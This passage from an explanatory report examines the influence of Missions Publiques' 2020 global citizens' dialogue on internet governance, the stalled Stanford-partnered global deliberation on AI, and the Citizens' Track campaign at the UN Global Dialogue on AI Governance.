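Simon Kreye of the German foreign office had not expected education to come first and had thought it perhaps "too soft" a response to disinformation, though he said his ministry already supported such work abroad. He also took the exposure figures as confirmation that disinformation crosses borders. But those figures measured how exposed people thought others were, and in surveys about the media, people often say others are more affected than they are themselves.

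Livia Walpen of Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications made the most concrete proposal. She accepted that a worldwide dialogue could not be held every year and suggested that a representative selection of citizens from all regions could discuss the IGF's main themes annually. She offered further Swiss support but gave no budget or date.

Kreye also promised to use the results in European debates on disinformation and mentioned the EU's coming Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. The European Commission published its proposal for the act on 15 December 2020, less than six weeks later, so the dialogue had little chance to shape the first draft. It could still have influenced the negotiations that followed, but according to Participedia, the organisers presented the results to the German government and the Commission in late 2021, when those negotiations were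 well advanced.

### The evidence of influence

Missions Publiques publicised the findings at events in 2020 and 2021. CIGF (2020), the report of Canada's national internet governance forum, lists an information session on the project in November 2020. In *Internet Governance with and for Citizens*, Tazi (2020) invited readers to a public presentation on 14 December. The company returned to the IGF in 2021 with an open forum and a stand. The stand offered infographics and videos of the results, according to Missions Publiques' *IGF 2021 Village Booth 36* (2021).

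These events gave officials a chance to hear the results, but that does not show that the results influenced them. A citation in a policy document would not prove influence either, because governments often cite consultations to support decisions they have already made. Showing that a dialogue changed a decision would require evidence of what officials had planned beforehand and why they changed it.

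The prospectus lists three national "success stories". In Pakistan, a minister attended a dialogue and backed a large participatory process. In Namibia, a minister publicly promised to consider the results. Both show political interest, but neither is a change in policy. The company makes a bigger claim about Rwanda, where it says its partnership contributed to a law for start-ups and played "a pivotal role" in the national AI policy. It does not identify any provision that came from the dialogue or quote a Rwandan official who credits the dialogue. Rwanda is the most promising case to investigate, and comparing drafts of the AI policy could largely show whether the dialogue influenced it.

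The evidence is weaker for the company's suggestion that its 2018 workshops helped put the environment on the IGF's 2020 agenda. People at the IGF had formed a coalition on the internet and climate change about a decade before the workshops. The claim would be stronger if records showed that the forum's advisory group discussed the workshops while preparing the 2020 programme.

In the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) session description for its 2021 open forum, the company set itself the more ambitious goal of making citizens' dialogues and other deliberative formats "part of the internet governance process" by 2025. It did not specify what would count. On a loose reading, an occasional dialogue with a presentation at the IGF would be enough, and the company had already done that in 2020. A stricter reading would require something like Walpen's annual panel, with a regular place in the programme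 and someone obliged to respond.

The UN General Assembly reviewed the IGF in December 2025 and made it a permanent forum. This gives advocates of citizens' deliberation a stable institution to work with, but does not by itself give ordinary citizens a role in it. The company has not been shown to have met its goal in the stricter sense.

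## The plan for a global citizens' dialogue on AI

Missions Publiques has tried twice to organise a successor to the 2020 dialogue. In 2023 it proposed a dialogue in about 70 countries on AI and the metaverse. In 2024 it joined Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in planning a larger one on AI alone. The two later set a target of 10,000 people in more than 100 countries. By December 2026 the second project's only documented deliberation was an assembly of about 70 students.

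### The 2023 proposal

The first proposal grew out of a citizens' panel on virtual worlds that Missions Publiques helped the European Commission design and run in early 2023. Virtual worlds are shared online environments, which technology companies were then promoting as the metaverse. About 140 randomly selected people from the EU's 27 member states met over three weekends and wrote 23 recommendations for a strategy that the Commission published that July. The technology was hard to explain, so the organisers let participants try it.

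One recommendation asked for EU rules on digital identity and on when people may stay anonymous, and members added that the EU should raise the matter with other regions. Missions Publiques took this as a sign that members wanted the dialogue to go beyond Europe, although they had asked for the EU to talk to other governments, not for a worldwide citizens' dialogue.

The company planned to run pilots in five countries and give a presentation at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, then hold the full dialogue in June 2024. "Ambassadors" from the local events would then meet to combine the results. The timing was good because governments were due to agree on digital policy at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024.

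The choice of the metaverse as the subject was weaker. The company argued that the metaverse was new enough for citizens to influence and offered a simple way into harder questions about access, governance and the environment. AI was one of these questions, mainly because of its uses in virtual worlds, such as live interpretation. Making AI secondary to the metaverse was odd half a year after the release of ChatGPT. One sample question was about what makes for "a joyful and fulfilling experience in the Metaverse", which assumes that people want to use it.

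The 70-country dialogue almost certainly did not take place. When two of the company's staff described its record in early 2025, they cited the 2020 dialogue but mentioned none in 2024. The five pilots are harder to rule out because such small events could easily go unmentioned, but the company's later articles on its AI work include no results from them.

### The coalition and the Global Digital Compact

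By the time of the summit, Missions Publiques had dropped the metaverse and was looking for partners for a dialogue on AI. It presented the idea with Stanford at a side event near the UN's New York headquarters. Its invitation, *A Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance*, described a process for "thousands" of people reflecting the diversity of the world's population. According to 1014, the cultural organisation that hosted the event, the speakers presented a timeline for 2024 and 2025 and asked the audience about possible topics.

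The coalition formally launched on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The launch was a one-hour session at the École normale supérieure, according to ENS-PSL's *Lancement de la Coalition mondiale pour une gouvernance inclusive de l’IA*. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* reports that more than 80 civil society organisations and companies and about a dozen academic partners are involved, with support from the governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

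In Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, Elio Charbonnier and Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques use stronger language, writing that the three governments have "joined" the coalition and that the UN has "committed" to it. Neither article names a ministry, a sum of money or anything a government agreed to do. Switzerland's interest is the best documented, since its foreign ministry was a partner in a 2026 meeting at which Vergne presented the coalition.

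The coalition presents its work as a response to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted at the summit. The company quotes the Compact on "engaging in a global dialogue on AI governance" and on taking users' perspectives into account. The two articles word the second quotation differently, so at least one of them does not give the Compact's exact text.

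Neither phrase asks for a citizens' dialogue. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the resulting UN forum as one for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", a term that in internet policy has usually meant organisations. The coalition can fairly argue that this wording leaves room for ordinary citizens, but Charbonnier and Vergne overstate the case when they say the coalition puts the Compact's "request into action".

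### How the Deliberative Poll would work

For its first cycle, in 2025 and 2026, the coalition planned to combine local deliberations with a global Deliberative Poll. The 10,000 participants would match their own country's population by age, gender and education. Achieving this would correct the 2020 sample's tilt towards young people. Missions Publiques calls the local events "citizens' assemblies" in one article and "deliberative dialogues" in the other. Assemblies take longer, so the choice of format affects the cost.

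A Deliberative Poll follows a fixed sequence:

1. The organisers invite a random sample of the population.
2. Everyone who agrees to take part answers a questionnaire.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and then put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the same questionnaire again.
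6. In some polls, a comparison group answers both questionnaires without deliberating.

Stanford has already used the method on a global scale in two forums run with Meta. In the first, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries deliberated on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The second, on AI chatbots, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met in 166 groups on an AI-moderated video platform, and each country had its own comparison group.

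With the comparison group, researchers can estimate how much deliberation itself changes opinions. Suppose that support for a rule on chatbots rises from 50% to 62% among people who deliberate, and from 50% to 54% among people who do not. The estimated effect of deliberating is (62 − 50) − (54 − 50), or 8 percentage points. The other 4 points come from something that affected both groups, such as the news or answering the first questionnaire.

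The 2020 questionnaires, which mostly recorded opinions after discussion, could not separate these effects.

A comparison group still can't show which part of the event changed people's minds. Participants in the chatbot forum ended with a more positive view of AI. In an earlier Stanford poll on using AI to help decide refugee placement, welfare-to-work schemes and parole, support rose as participants learned about the cases. Better understanding could explain both results, but so could a briefing that made the benefits more vivid than the risks. The main safeguard is the panel of competing experts, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

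The planned sample would also give less precise results than one might expect from 10,000 people. If everyone took part in the poll, each country would have about 100 participants and a margin of error of about ten points. To get a global figure, the organisers would have to weight countries by population, and 200 people from India and China would then account for more than a third of the result.

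With equal samples, the effective sample size is the number of people per country divided by the sum of the squared population shares. India and China contribute about 0.06 to that sum, and the other countries bring it to between 0.07 and 0.08. With 100 people per country and a sum of 0.075, the effective sample size is about 1,300. The global result would have a margin of error of nearly three points, compared with one point for a simple random sample of 10,000. This is precise enough for most purposes if India and China both take part.

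The two halves of the design could make up for each other's weaknesses. A poll on Stanford's video platform would miss people without a good internet connection, whom local partners can reach in person. But the organisers could not simply add the two sets of answers together, because the participants and the discussions would differ in kind.

### What had taken place by December 2026

The École normale supérieure and Yale University held the student assembly during the Paris summit. Charbonnier and Vergne say the students developed concrete proposals at local and global levels, but neither their article nor the company's other one describes the proposals. Students are convenient for testing a format, but they do not represent the wider public.

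The main programme slipped repeatedly. The New York timeline covered 2024 and 2025, and the one at the Paris launch covered 2025 and 2026. In spring 2026 the coalition was still planning its poll, according to Tim Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Davies works for Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. He was recommending the coalition to the UN, so he would have had good reason to mention any results.

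There is no evidence that the coalition had held any local deliberations or a global poll by December 2026. Lack of money is a likely reason. Davies told the UN that a clear commitment to engage with such projects would help them raise funds.

Some people had expected much faster progress. Shortly after the launch, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *world citizen assembly about ai announcement*, predicted that many assemblies would soon take place. It urged funders to prioritize communication more and AI safety researchers to consider speaking in public.

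Stanford has meanwhile continued with other partners. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes an "Industry-Wide Forum", which the lab led in collaboration with companies, where members of the public deliberated on AI agents. There is no evidence that this forum was part of the coalition's programme.

Such projects also raise a problem of independence. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that a speaker asked whether deliberations can provide democratic oversight of the organisations that commission them or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". The speaker considered them useful building blocks but not a complete system. This criticism would apply less to a coalition with many funders than to a forum run with a single company.

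### The UN dialogue and the Citizens' Track

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance began without a global citizens' dialogue to inform it. The General Assembly set up the UN Dialogue in August 2025 to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it makes no binding rules. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres said the meeting "gives every country a seat at the table", as ITU (2026) reported.

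Campaigners for a "Citizens' Track" want to add a regular place for the public. Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, hosted the campaign's opening meeting online in March 2026. According to Connected by Data, more than 50 people came, and Vergne presented the coalition and We, the Internet as one of six examples of existing practice. The organisers drew on a similar track at the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists Missions Publiques and the coalition as supporters.

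In his submission, Davies asked the UN to identify questions that need wide public discussion and to invite assemblies around the world to debate them before the 2027 meeting. He wanted the UN's scientific panel on AI to address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. He also asked that affected communities have a say in checking whether governments keep their commitments, and that there be a system for telling participants what happened to their ideas.

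The campaign's central demand is for "docking points", set places in the official process where decision-makers consider the results of public deliberations. A docking point could be a chance to influence the agenda beforehand or a slot in the main programme. In the longer term, the campaign wants a transnational civic assembly to use them too. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a summary of the campaign's July white paper, Davies also asks funders to pay for both local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global meetings.

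Docking points would address a weakness of the 2020 dialogue, whose findings nobody at the Internet Governance Forum had a duty to answer.

The campaign got some of the smaller things it asked for. It launched its white paper at an official side event of the UN dialogue, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. It also had a stand at AI for Good, a UN summit in Geneva at the same time, where it showed a collection of more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI.

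There is no sign that the UN has agreed to the larger demands. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs saw in Geneva: the promise and wider effects of AI, divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", but none mentions a citizens' track. The UN's page for the 2027 meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists governments, the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community as participants.

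Even the groups that already have access are dissatisfied. Participants at a Geneva event on human rights and AI concluded that UN processes had created places to talk but had not made clear how outside contributions affect the outcome, the Global Network Initiative reported. A docking point could have the same problem if officials listened but never had to reply.

The campaign also has little time. In late July, Connected by Data (2026) described a goal of hundreds of community assemblies feeding into the next UN dialogue, but the next steps had no dedicated budget. In September the organisers were still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. The UN has since set that dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

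### One global process or many local ones

Supporters of citizens' deliberation disagree about whether a global process is worth the money. Before the Paris summit, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argued for what they call "AI localism" in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Stefaan Verhulst co-founded GovLab, a governance research centre, and Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

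Their main objection to a global assembly is that no world authority has the power to carry out its recommendations. They also think that global deliberation produces statements too broad to use. They cite an earlier global assembly on climate change, whose declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements. One was that governments and people must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement.

Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that local deliberation brings in knowledge of how people use AI in a particular hospital or school. People are more likely to trust a process when they can watch it affect a decision nearby, and to accept a system they helped to shape. Verhulst and Chwalisz point to 153 examples in GovLab's database of local AI governance. The count shows that cities and regions are active, but not how many of the initiatives involved citizens or worked well.

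Davies's submission to the UN contains a better example. In 2025 the UK's education department commissioned a project in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions of generative AI. More than 1,000 students took part in six weeks, and Davies says their views led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. His assessment is not independent, because his organisation lists the project as its own. But the claim is specific enough to check, and the department that commissioned the discussions had the power to change the standards.

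That example was national, and Verhulst and Chwalisz propose citizens' assemblies on AI policy for the whole European Union, which has about 450 million people. Their argument therefore depends less on distance than on the need for an assembly to advise a body that can act on its advice. At present, such bodies are mostly local, national or European.

The best argument for global deliberation is that some decisions are beyond the reach of any one country. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, apply this argument to the race to build the most powerful AI systems. They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a game theory situation where everyone does best by cooperating but each settles for less if they expect the others not to cooperate.

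Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average. This is better than racing only if 4p is greater than 3, so each country needs to be more than 75% confident that the other will slow down.

Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators engaged by AI companies can reassure a rival, especially when the companies set the safety thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

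Such an assembly could reasonably judge how much risk people should have to accept, but it would take inspectors to find out whether a data centre was secretly training a more powerful model. The United States and China would also have to trust how members were selected and briefed, and either government could prevent its own residents from taking part freely. An assembly might strengthen an agreement the two governments already wanted, but is unlikely to produce one by itself.

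There are several ways to organise global deliberation besides a single large assembly. In September 2024 Connected by Data set out five:

- **A citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports.** A small British panel did something similar in 2023, when it spent four days following the UK's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations.
- **An independent global assembly.** The one linked to the 2025 climate conference brought together 100 people, chosen by lot, for more than 40 hours of learning.
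- **Distributed dialogues**, in which local groups discuss common questions.
- **A collective intelligence process**, which uses technology to gather and combine many people's views.
- **Adding AI to other deliberations**, which would save the cost of a separate process.

The coalition plans to hold a distributed dialogue accompanied by a poll. It presents the dialogue's size as an advantage, but some people at the opening meeting of the Citizens' Track worried that "scaling" participation could follow the logic of big technology companies. Others said that a process could reach more people and stay meaningful if it grew through many small discussions.

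Verhulst and Chwalisz do not reject global governance, and Davies wants decisions taken as locally as possible, so the practical dispute is mostly about what to fund first. A local event can be useful even if no other country takes part, provided a decision-maker is waiting for its results, but a global poll has no results to report until most of its countries have taken part. The coalition could do some of both if partners added national sessions to the common programme, as some did in 2020, and used them for an AI decision that their own government or city is about to make.
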